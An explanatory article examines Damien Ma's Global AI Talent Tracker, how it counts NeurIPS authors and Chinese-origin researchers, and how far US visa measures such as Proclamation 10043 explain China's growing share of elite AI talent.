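# Damien Ma on AI Talent Flows and US Immigration Policy Toward Chinese Researchers

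## Who Damien Ma is and what his talent data measure

Damien Ma directs Carnegie China, the East Asian research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He bases much of what he argues about artificial intelligence on the Global AI Talent Tracker, a series of studies of where the field's leading researchers took their degrees and where they work now. He says the United States still attracts Chinese researchers, but more of them now stay in China than a few years ago, partly because of US visa policy. Ma and Binyi Yang (2026), in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, say more are probably staying because it has become easier to find work in China's AI industry and harder to get into the United States, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma made a policy recommendation in *The Washington Post* in November 2026. According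 to the Chinese news site Phoenix, in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), he wants Washington to repeal Proclamation 10043, which bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers.

Ma led MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank in Chicago, where he began studying AI talent flows. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and that December he became director of Carnegie China (Carnegie Endowment, *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director*, 2025), where the talent tracker is now housed.

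He did not write every edition of it. In *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), the Paulson Institute credited the 2020 edition to Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at MacroPolo, and Ishan Banerjee. That notice quotes both Sheehan and Ma. Sheehan warned that America's advantage "will disappear" if it closes its doors to foreign researchers, while Ma said only that policy decisions need sound data. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) names Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese as lead authors of the 2023 edition. Ma and Yang signed the 2026 edition.

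### How the tracker works

In *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Odd Lots, Ma explained that his team had identified three things an AI industry needs: computing power, training data and highly trained people. Hardly anyone had looked at the people. They are also fairly easy to count, because much AI research is published openly under its authors' names. MacroPolo had already given that reason in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker. (The Ma cited in that study is a colleague, Joy Dantong Ma.) In 2026 Ma and Yang called the contest between American and Chinese models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". The case for counting researchers doesn't depend on that stronger claim, which leaves out that the two countries' labs also differ a good deal in the chips they can get.

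Ma's data cover only researchers with papers accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective conferences in the field, and he counts all of them as elite. He told Odd Lots that the conference's focus on neural networks and large language models attracts the sort of researcher who would want to work for Google, OpenAI or Baidu.

The team selects authors from the papers accepted at one year's conference and records the country where each one took a first degree, went to graduate school, and works or studies now. It then calculates each country's share and traces the researchers' paths between countries. Ma considers the location of graduate school especially informative, because people tend to look for work near the place where they did their master's or doctorate.

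The career of the computer scientist Kaiming He, whose story opens Ma's *Washington Post* article, shows how the coding works. According to Phoenix, he went from Tsinghua University in Beijing to a doctorate in Hong Kong, then to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and now holds a tenured post at MIT and a position at Google DeepMind. His Tsinghua degree permanently sets his country of origin as China, and his present workplace is in the United States. His years at Microsoft in Beijing are harder to classify. MacroPolo's 2019 study went by the employer's headquarters, so it counted researchers in that laboratory as working for an American institution. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the companion essay to the 2020 edition, used headquarters to chart researchers at US institutions but physical location to chart where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up. It also included current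 graduate students in the US total, so "working in" a country can mean studying there.

| | 2020 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | a small random sample | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| Main authors of the study | Sheehan, Banerjee | Huang, Cortese | Ma, Yang |

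The main change in method is the larger sample. For the 2020 edition, MacroPolo picked about 700 authors from a random subset of the papers, according to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021); Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give the exact number as 675. The 2026 sample of 10,280, reported in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), is about 40 percent of all the authors that year. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that two people could manage this because the career histories came from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers fill in their own histories. AI coding tools helped process them, and humans checked the results.

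With a simple random sample of 675, the margin of error for a share near one half is almost four percentage points, compared with less than one point for a sample of 10,280. The larger sample improves precision most for small subgroups. In 2019, MacroPolo's estimate of the share of Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States after graduate school there was based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed, and had a margin of error of 22 points.

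But a large sample can still be biased. Stan describes the 10,280 as authors with full career histories. If a complete profile was required for inclusion, the sample is not random and leaves out researchers with incomplete profiles. *The Economist*'s own count of NeurIPS 2025 gives some reason to take this seriously. Phoenix reports that the magazine found 51 percent of authors had started out in China, compared with Ma and Yang's 57 percent. Sampling error cannot explain a six-point gap in a sample this large. Some of the gap may arise because the two counts cover different populations, since City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the magazine's figure as covering presenting researchers.

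### The "top 20%" and the "top 2%"

The earlier editions labelled their main sample the top 20 percent or so of AI talent and a smaller group within it the top 2 percent. These percentages are roughly acceptance rates at one conference, though they sound like a ranking of the world's researchers.

The label "top ~20%" comes from the NeurIPS acceptance rate, which was 21.6 percent of submitted papers in 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts the 2022 rate at 25.6 percent. These rates leave out researchers who never submit to NeurIPS. The labels also treat all coauthors of a paper alike. The 2025 papers averaged more than four authors each, and a student who ran some of the experiments counts for as much as the scientist who had the idea.

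The 2 percent are authors whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation, and the share of papers chosen grew between 2019 and 2022. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists 36 orals from 6,743 submissions, about half a percent, while the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) lists 184 main orals from 9,634 full submissions, or 1.9 percent. This growth may explain part of a result from the 2023 edition that MIT Technology Review put first in its summary, the rise in the Chinese share of the most elite group from about a tenth in 2019 to 26 percent in 2022. At the 2018 conference, Chinese-born researchers made up about 9 percent of oral presenters but about 25 percent of all accepted authors. If that pattern still held, choosing more papers for oral presentation would have raised their share even with no change in who was doing good work. It is hard to tell how much of the rise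 comes from this. Ma and Yang's key takeaways for 2025 give no separate figures for oral presenters.

### What the sample leaves out

"Chinese-origin" means a first degree from a Chinese university, which Sheehan and Zhuang call "a rough proxy for country of origin". Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American, while someone who left Tsinghua twenty years ago and has since become a US citizen counts as Chinese. In 2019 MacroPolo tried to improve on this by using the location of a person's high school where it could find one, but conceded that the proxy was still imperfect. The first degree is good enough for most purposes, but it is a real limitation for visa policy, because visa rules apply to nationality and immigration status and the tracker records neither. It therefore can't be used to work out how many of the Chinese-origin researchers in the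 United States hold a student visa, a green card or an American passport.

A conference sample also covers only work published there. Companies keep much of their work on their best models private, and an engineer who spends three years on an unreleased system may have no paper to show for it. The company rosters that are public don't settle how much this distorts the sample. In the NeurIPS 2019 sample, 27 percent of researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China. Phoenix cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list on which half of the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The first roster is well below the conference figure and the second well above it, so the conference is an unreliable guide to any particular laboratory.

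Measuring AI talent differently can change which countries appear important. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief on the AI workforce, uses professional profiles and job postings that the firm Revelio Labs collects, in a dataset of 616 million people across all occupations. Interface finds that the United States and India dominate by volume. In Ma and Yang's data, India is a declining source of elite researchers and has no institution in the top ranking. Both findings can be right, because India may supply many people who build and run AI systems but few who publish at NeurIPS. Ma told Odd Lots that his team did not "pretend that this is comprehensive".

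### Accumulated moves, not a year's migration

The tracker's tables are easy to misread as migration statistics. Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" while China had a net loss of 1,729. A reader could wrongly conclude that about two thousand people moved to the United States that year.

The arithmetic indicates that the "net gain in 2025" is the number of sampled researchers who work in a country minus the number who went to college there. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares as 34.2 percent for the United States and 40.6 percent for China. Of the 10,280 researchers in the sample, then, about 3,520 worked in the United States. About 13 percent of the sample, or 1,340 people, had taken a first degree there. The difference is close to 2,180, which matches the published gain, allowing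 for rounding. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690. A person who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford in 2004 and never went back therefore adds one to the American figure for 2025, just as a person who arrived last spring does.

The same study's ratio of 30 to 1 works in the same way. For every sampled researcher with an American first degree who works in China, thirty with a Chinese first degree work in the United States. Ma and Yang call this a balance of "talent flows", and newspapers have followed them. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times, presented the ratio as thirty people moving one way for each one who "made the opposite journey". That is defensible if the moves could have happened at any time in a career, but few readers will take it that way. The News International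 wrongly reported that the number of US-based researchers with a Chinese degree had grown by four percentage points "last year". Their share of researchers in the United States grew by that much between the 2022 and 2025 samples.

Comparing two editions doesn't measure migration either, because each edition draws a new set of authors. China's retention rate, the share of its graduates who now work in the country, can rise because fewer people leave, because more come back, or because a growing conference lets in more young authors who are still at Chinese universities and have not yet had the chance to leave. Telling these causes apart requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did that with the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in the 2019 sample, looking up where each worked six years later. Ma has not published a study of that kind.

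The tracker doesn't record why researchers move, but Ma has become more confident about the reasons over time. Asked on Odd Lots in 2024 why fewer researchers were moving to the United States, he mentioned the pandemic, other countries' efforts to keep their people and possible immigration troubles, and said he would be "a little hesitant to give definitive conclusions". By 2026 he and Yang thought the likely reasons were jobs in China and tighter US visas. They may well be right, but the new edition collected the same facts about each person as the old ones, only for many more people, so evidence that visas are a cause has to come from elsewhere.

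### Can the editions be compared?

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, about four times the 1,428 it accepted in 2019. An author accepted in 2025 may therefore not stand as far above the rest of the field as one accepted in 2019. If much of the growth came from Chinese universities, China's share of the "elite" would rise partly because more researchers counted as elite.

MacroPolo answered this in 2023 by citing the acceptance rate and arguing that the conference, though larger, was still among the most selective in AI. Ma and Yang still take this view and call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. They also argue that using the same conference each time allows "apples-to-apples comparisons" and that NeurIPS picks out the people most likely to push the technology forward. Staying with NeurIPS extends what they say is the only continuous series on elite AI talent over the past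 six years.

The argument from continuity is the best of these. If Ma had switched to another conference or added several, nobody could tell whether a change in the shares came from a real shift among researchers or from the new choice of conferences. The argument from selectivity is weaker, because a steady acceptance rate is little evidence of quality when the pool of submissions has changed. Using the same conference also doesn't make the editions fully comparable, because the 2026 edition replaced a small random sample with a very large one that relies on researchers' own profiles.

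The 2022 baseline has also changed. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing in 2025 from the published results, reported that the US had 42 percent of elite researchers in 2022 and China had 28 percent. Ma and Yang give 46 and 27 percent for the same year. A changed rule for students or for multinational employers could produce a difference of that size. China leads in 2025 regardless of which baseline is used, but the US share fell twelve points from 2022 on Ma and Yang's figures and eight on the older ones.

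## Does the US lead depend on Chinese researchers?

Ma thinks the US lead depends largely on Chinese researchers. According to Phoenix, he argued in *The Washington Post* that Proclamation 10043 should be repealed because rapid US progress at the frontier of AI relies heavily on top talent from China. In his data, about two fifths of the elite AI researchers at US institutions have a first degree from a Chinese university, more than have one from an American university. It is harder to say whether the US would lose its lead without them, because the lead also comes from chips and money.

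Ma argues that Chinese universities educate a large share of the world's best AI undergraduates, that some of those graduates go to the United States for a master's degree or doctorate, and that most of them then stay there to work.

### From a Chinese degree to an American job

China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, Phoenix reports, while the United States awarded 500,000. These totals are weak evidence about the very best students, and Ma told Odd Lots that he expected China's new AI courses to produce too many mid-level technicians. Data on conference authors are better evidence. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) reports that nine of the ten universities where NeurIPS 2025 authors most often took their first degrees are Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4 percent of the authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT,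 the leading American university.

In the Odd Lots interview, Ma used "path dependence" to explain where researchers work after graduate school. Nearly all elite AI researchers have a doctorate or at least a master's, so nearly all have to choose a country for graduate school. Ma said that people who come to the United States for graduate school mostly stay, unless a very lucrative offer draws them home or elsewhere.

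There is good evidence that most Chinese researchers who go abroad stay there, though the tendency has weakened. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. Most still had not returned, and the magazine reports the same for those who studied in America. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on researchers already at US institutions and also found that the large majority had stayed.

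None of this proves that graduate school keeps people in the country. Students who already hope to live in California are more likely to apply to Stanford, and they might have ended up in the United States anyway. Admitting another thousand Chinese students might therefore add fewer long-term researchers than past rates suggest. But graduate school is how most of them first enter the country, and fewer are taking that route. The Economist reported that by 2025 about three fifths of the Chinese graduates in its sample had continued their studies in China.

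### A smaller share of the world, a more Chinese workforce

Ma and Yang found large changes between the 2022 and 2025 conferences. The figures in the table are theirs, except the American origin share for 2022, which comes from a New York Times story on the earlier edition, *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* (2024).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
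| Elite researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Elite researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Elite researchers with a first degree from the United States | about 18% | 13% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States still employs far more elite researchers than it educates as undergraduates. In the 2025 sample, it had a net gain of 2,145 people, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

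About two thirds of the researchers in the sample who work in the United States took their first degree abroad. About 13 percent of the sample took a first degree in the United States, and 89 percent of those people work there now. Multiplying the two gives 11.6 percent of the sample, which is about a third of the 34.2 percent who work in the United States, by the more exact figure in The Information.

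Most of that two thirds is Chinese. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's finding that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had come from China. Ma and Yang say the share has since risen by four percentage points. That would make it about 42 percent, but not exactly, because they also revised some of the 2022 figures. Researchers from everywhere else, including India and Europe, make up only about a quarter.

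In 2024, Ma told Odd Lots that top AI research in US institutions was "almost a Chinese-American duopoly", with researchers of Chinese and American origin making up 75 percent of the total. If researchers of Chinese origin made up 38 percent, those of American origin made up about 37 percent. By 2025, the shares were roughly 42 percent Chinese and 34 percent American. The combined share had barely changed, but the Chinese group was now clearly larger.

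Between 2022 and 2025, the US share of the world's elite researchers fell from 46 to 34 percent, while the Chinese-origin share of elite researchers working in the United States rose from 38 to 42 percent. As a share of the world total, Chinese-origin researchers in the United States fell from about 18 percent to 14, and everyone else working there fell from about 29 percent to 20. Chinese-origin researchers became a larger part of the US workforce because their share of the fast-growing world total fell proportionally less than that of their US colleagues.

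The number of authors probably rose everywhere. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States grew by about 60 percent and the number working in China more than tripled.

American institutions have come to depend more on Chinese researchers while attracting a smaller proportion of them. On the figures Ma and Yang use, about 38 percent of all Chinese-origin elite researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and about 25 percent did in 2025. Their conclusion from the four-point rise that the United States "remains a magnet" for Chinese talent is therefore only partly right.

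### A second count of the same conference

The Economist used MacroPolo's method to analyze NeurIPS 2025. It drew 600 accepted papers at random and looked up the education of their almost 4,000 authors.

| NeurIPS 2025 | Ma and Yang | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | 32% |
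| Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States | about 42% | about 35% |

Both counts put China ahead as a place of work and far ahead as a place of origin. The Economist also found that roughly 35 percent of US-based authors earned their first degrees in America, and about the same share earned them in China. So roughly 65 percent earned theirs abroad, close to the two thirds implied by Ma's data.

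Ma's method has a weakness in that it counts every coauthor equally. In a chart that accompanied the article, The Economist counted papers by lead author instead, and found 2,152 with a lead author in China and 1,810 with one in the United States, or about 37 and 31 percent of all accepted papers. So China's lead by workplace isn't just a result of Chinese papers having more authors.

It is unclear whether the Chinese share of the US AI workforce has grown since 2022. Ma and Yang report a rise from about 38 percent to 42 percent in 2025, while The Economist's 2025 figure of 35 percent would mean a slight fall. The 2022 figure is uncertain because it came from a small sample. If that sample was about as large as the 2019 sample of 675 people, only about 310 of them worked in the United States, and the margin of error on the 38 percent was more than five points. The rise since 2022 is therefore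 one of Ma's less secure results. The rise since 2019, when the share was 27 percent, is much safer because both 2025 figures are well above that.

Some of the difference may come from how The Economist drew its sample. It picked papers and then included their authors, so someone with five papers at the conference had five chances of being included. Ma and Yang sampled from a list of authors, which gives more weight to people with a single paper. Many of those people are probably students, and the data firm Digital Science told The Economist that students make up 47 percent of active AI researchers in China, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

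The agreement between the two counts would be stronger evidence if they had used different methods or conferences. The Economist took its figures for 2019 and 2022 from MacroPolo, so only the 2025 figures are an independent check. Both counts are also subject to any bias in who publishes at NeurIPS. The Economist points to the secrecy of American companies and to Chinese scientists' need for papers at top conferences to win promotion. Either would make China look stronger at NeurIPS than it is.

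### Would the United States still lead without them?

By Ma's count, the United States already has fewer elite researchers than China, so its remaining lead must come from something else, which Ma and Yang identify as the models themselves. They write that every few months an American laboratory releases the best model yet, and a Chinese model that anyone can download soon comes close to it. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study from April that found China had nearly erased the US lead.

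China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but American companies have the best models. They make up for smaller numbers with what The Economist describes as deep pools of capital and a regular supply of Nvidia's best chips. This is a real objection to any simple version of Ma's claim, including his and Yang's description of the model race as a proxy competition for talent. But it doesn't show that the researchers are dispensable, because laboratories still need people who know how to use the chips.

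In the extreme case that every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States moved to China, China's share of elite researchers would rise from 41 percent to about 55, and the US share would fall from 34 percent to about 20. American laboratories would find it very hard to replace them with people from other countries, at least for a few years, because those countries together now supply only about 8 of the 34 percentage points in the US share, and India's share of elite researchers is falling.

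The limited public information about the leading laboratories is consistent with this. Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), report that Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers when he unveiled Meta's superintelligence laboratory. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China. The Economist's lower figure of 15 percent for GPT-5 comes from a list of 483 people that includes marketing and design staff, so the share of Chinese graduates among the researchers could well be higher. Metz and Tan also quote Sheehan as saying that the US AI industry is "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent".

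American companies also benefit from some researchers in China. At Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, Kaiming He and his coauthors wrote their paper on deep residual learning, a technique that most generative AI models now use. Metz and Tan cite an analysis by the company alphaXiv, which found that American and Chinese researchers have collaborated on AI research more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers.

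The United States probably depends on Chinese-origin researchers to stay at the frontier. Ma needs a stronger conclusion to support his policy advice, because this one concerns only people already in the country. Many of them arrived long ago, and some are US citizens whom no visa rule affects. The country's need for new arrivals depends on how quickly the current researchers retire or leave and who else could replace them.

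### DeepSeek and researchers who never left China

In a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, published up to its V4 model of April 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

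Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems. It trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States.

The second finding is well supported and important, but it concerns how much China depends on the United States, not the reverse. Google would still need its Chinese-origin staff even if nobody at DeepSeek had foreign experience. If anything, the finding makes the American position look more precarious, since a student who can do frontier research in Hangzhou has less reason to go to Stanford. It does undermine the argument that the United States could hold back Chinese AI by refusing to train Chinese students.

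China's independence is also less complete among DeepSeek's top researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 researchers with some US affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. However, The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. These findings may be compatible, because an affiliation can be brief. In the 2025 edition of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63 percent of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the country.

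Their evidence that the United States fails to keep people is much weaker. They report that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China and that a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain, which seems to contradict Ma's point about graduate school. But a list of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will include many who went back to China and few who stayed in the United States. The finding about long stays also involves only 13 people with five or more years in the United States. Ma's sample is far better suited to estimating how many stay, because it includes researchers in both countries.

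### China recruits few foreigners

American laboratories rely on foreign researchers, but Chinese laboratories have almost none. Ma and Yang call the movement between the two countries "still largely a one-way flow of talent". In their sample, 57 percent of researchers have a Chinese first degree, and 69 percent of those people work in China, which comes to 39.3 percent of the sample. In total, 40.6 percent of the sample works in China. Roughly 97 percent of China's elite researchers are therefore home-grown, compared with a third of those in the United States by the same calculation.

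The Chinese government is trying to change this. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered foreign researchers lucrative grants, according to the New York Times report in The Straits Times. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the results so far as limited.

The ratio between the two countries fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025, but that is poor evidence that recruitment is working. At 30 to 1, only about 50 people in the 2025 sample took a first degree in the United States and now work in China. Some of them are probably Chinese citizens who returned home after college in the US. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so that group may have been just two or three people, and one more or fewer would have changed the ratio greatly.

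The United States can draw on the best students of every country, while China for now draws almost entirely on its own, though it has so many graduates that it may not need many foreigners. The US advantage lasts only as long as foreigners want to come and can get in. Experts cited by IANS warn that Ma's data may not yet show the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research cuts, since many of the researchers in it decided to move to America years before those changes.

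## Visa restrictions and the researchers who never come

In September 2026, Ma and Yang named tighter US visas as a likely cause of Chinese researchers staying at home, alongside China's job market, and linked to the text of Proclamation 10043. Ma wasn't ready to blame visa policy when he spoke on Odd Lots in 2024.

Two months later, Ma called for repealing the order in a *Washington Post* article. Phoenix's summary of the article covers this proposal in one sentence and doesn't mention anything he would replace the order with. Ma could propose repeal without believing that visas are the main cause, since Washington decides who gets a visa but can do little about salaries in Hangzhou.

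### How Proclamation 10043 works

Trump signed the order on May 29, 2020, and it took effect on June 1. It bars Chinese nationals from coming for graduate study or research on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa if they have certain links to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Under that strategy, the Chinese government tries to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the armed forces. According to guidance from the University of Massachusetts (2020), a person has such a link if the organisation has ever funded or employed them, or if they have ever studied there or done research there or on its behalf.

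A consular officer therefore judges applicants by their former university or employer, not by anything they have done themselves. The government did not publish a list of the organisations with the order, so applicants have had to guess which ones it covers. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* passes on student reports that officers may be refusing people because of the Chinese university they attended as undergraduates.

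The test may now reach well into the AI industry. On June 10, 2026, the US Defense Department updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu. The legal note *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to a listed company may lead to visa refusal, though some of these companies have few or no military contracts. Both companies employ many AI researchers, so even a summer internship at Alibaba or Baidu could count against an applicant.

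The law firm Fragomen (2020) notes that the order exempts undergraduates. It also exempts US permanent residents and people whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion, but an AI researcher would have trouble claiming that last exemption. The order does not cover the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

The undergraduate exemption does little for the people Ma counts as Chinese, because they earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Most of those in the United States first came for graduate school, the level at which the order applies.

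Proclamation 10043 has no end date. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and it remains in force under Trump. A president could repeal it without Congress.

It is hard to say how many people the order has kept out. The State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under it by the autumn of 2020, and Boston University described it as affecting a "small number" of graduate students and researchers. For comparison, Chinese enrolment in US higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to a March 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. The order probably affects a larger share of AI researchers than of Chinese students in general, because it targets advanced technical work. It may also discourage applications from people who would have received a visa.

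### Measures since 2025

The Trump administration has announced three more measures since 2025 that could keep Chinese researchers away. Ma appears not to have written about any of them.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in December 2026 | Ma's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers | In force | Wants repeal |
| Visa revocations (announced May 2025) | Cancels visas that Chinese students already hold | Extent of use unclear | No known statement |
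| $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | Charges employers for certain new visas | Blocked in court, appeals pending | No known statement |
| Four-year limit on student stays (July 2026) | Makes students on longer courses apply for an extension | A judge struck it down in November 2026 | No known statement |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main targets in *Trump’s Crackdown on Foreign Student Visas Could Derail Critical AI Research* as students in sensitive fields or with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, objected in *Trump’s New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans’ Core Values* that the government had not explained its grounds or its procedure. The State Department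 doesn't need a new law to do this, because Congress has already given it authority to issue, refuse and revoke visas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026). Even if the department revokes few visas, a student choosing between Stanford and Tsinghua now has to consider the risk of losing one halfway through a doctorate.

The four-year limit would have added to that risk. Foreign students can normally stay as long as they comply with their visa conditions. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to admit most of them for a fixed period of up to four years and require them to apply for more time after that. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that the administration said this would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security. An American doctorate in computer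 science often takes about six years, so many doctoral students would have needed an extension. Chen (2026) found in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that the rule had increased concern among Chinese students in the United States and those planning to go. The rule never took effect because a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it in September 2026 and struck it down in November as "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the department's powers, according to Rahman (2026) in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*.

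The H-1B fee is also on hold, but its future is less certain. Employers used to pay between $2,000 and $5,000 per visa, and Trump's order raised that to $100,000. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump nevertheless extended the order in September, until September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). As of that month, two appeals were pending, one over Sorokin's ruling and one over another judge's decision to reject a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce.

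Even if the government wins, the fee may matter less to the researchers Ma studies than its size suggests. According to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), the original order did not apply to people already in the United States on student visas, or to renewals. A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins Google would be exempt. The fee would mainly affect researchers whom companies hire directly from abroad.

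These three measures came too late to explain much of the change in Ma's data. Any effect should appear first in enrolment. The AAU, an association of leading American research universities, cites federal data showing that new international enrolment fell by 17 percent in 2025–26 and graduate enrolment by 12 percent. Those figures cover students of every nationality and subject, and the association blames research cuts and hostile rhetoric as well as immigration policy. If many of the missing students would have gone into AI, the United States will have fewer new AI researchers from about 2030.

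### How much of China's gain could visas explain?

Ma and Yang's figures show two separate changes between the 2022 and 2025 samples. China educated a larger share of the world's elite AI researchers, and a larger share of those people worked in China. Visa limits can help explain the second change but don't directly explain the first.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
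| Share of those researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in China, as a share of all elite researchers | 26% | 39% |
| Chinese-origin researchers elsewhere, as a share of all elite researchers | 20% | 18% |

The third row is the product of the first two, and it rose by about 13 percentage points. If China's share of graduates had stayed at 46 percent and only retention had risen, the gain would have been 46 percent of 12 points, or 5.5. With the 2025 share of graduates, it would have been 57 percent of 12 points, or 6.8. Higher retention therefore accounts for 5.5 to 6.8 of the 13 points, and the remaining 6.3 to 7.6 come from China educating a larger share of the field.

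Visas could therefore account for at most about half of China's gain, and that much only if they were the sole reason retention rose, which Ma and Yang say they were not.

The calculation assumes that visa policy has no effect on how many Chinese graduates become elite researchers. That may not be quite true, because someone who cannot get into a strong American department might never publish at NeurIPS. The calculation also treats the two samples as comparable. The small 2022 sample may have contained only about 310 Chinese-origin researchers, which would give their retention rate a margin of error of more than five points. The true rise in retention could then be from about 6 to 18 points.

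The number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad has probably not fallen. Their share of the sample fell from about 20 percent to 18 percent, but if the number of authors grew as fast as the conference, the number abroad nearly doubled. Most of China's gain came from adding researchers at home, some of whom might have left if conditions had stayed as they were in 2022.

Those extra stayers are still enough to change which country leads. If visas caused the whole rise in retention and everyone affected would otherwise have worked in the United States, the US share of elite researchers in 2025 would have been about 41 percent without the restrictions and China's about 34 percent, the reverse of what Ma and Yang found. If visas caused half of the rise, the two countries would have been roughly level, at between 37 and 38 percent each.

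A 12-point rise in retention comes to about 1,750 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, or 350 a year if they had all started graduate school in the five autumns from 2020 to 2024. An order on graduate students could plausibly account for a good part of that, counting the people it discourages from applying. But nobody has published a count of the future AI researchers the United States has turned away, so there is no way to check.

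### Visas, jobs and the pandemic

The career of Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot, shows that China can attract researchers even when US visa rules don't push them away. He finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, in four years instead of the usual six or so, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Apple wanted him, and he could have gone to Stanford or MIT as a postdoctoral researcher, but he went home to start a company the year before Proclamation 10043. One founder's choice can't show how much jobs matter across thousands of researchers, but the article reports that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

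The order could help Ma explain a change between the two conferences, even though it was in force before both, because it affects each year's new students. By the 2022 conference it had affected only two or three intakes, and most of those students had not had long to publish. By 2025 it had affected five intakes, and the earliest of those students were finishing their doctorates.

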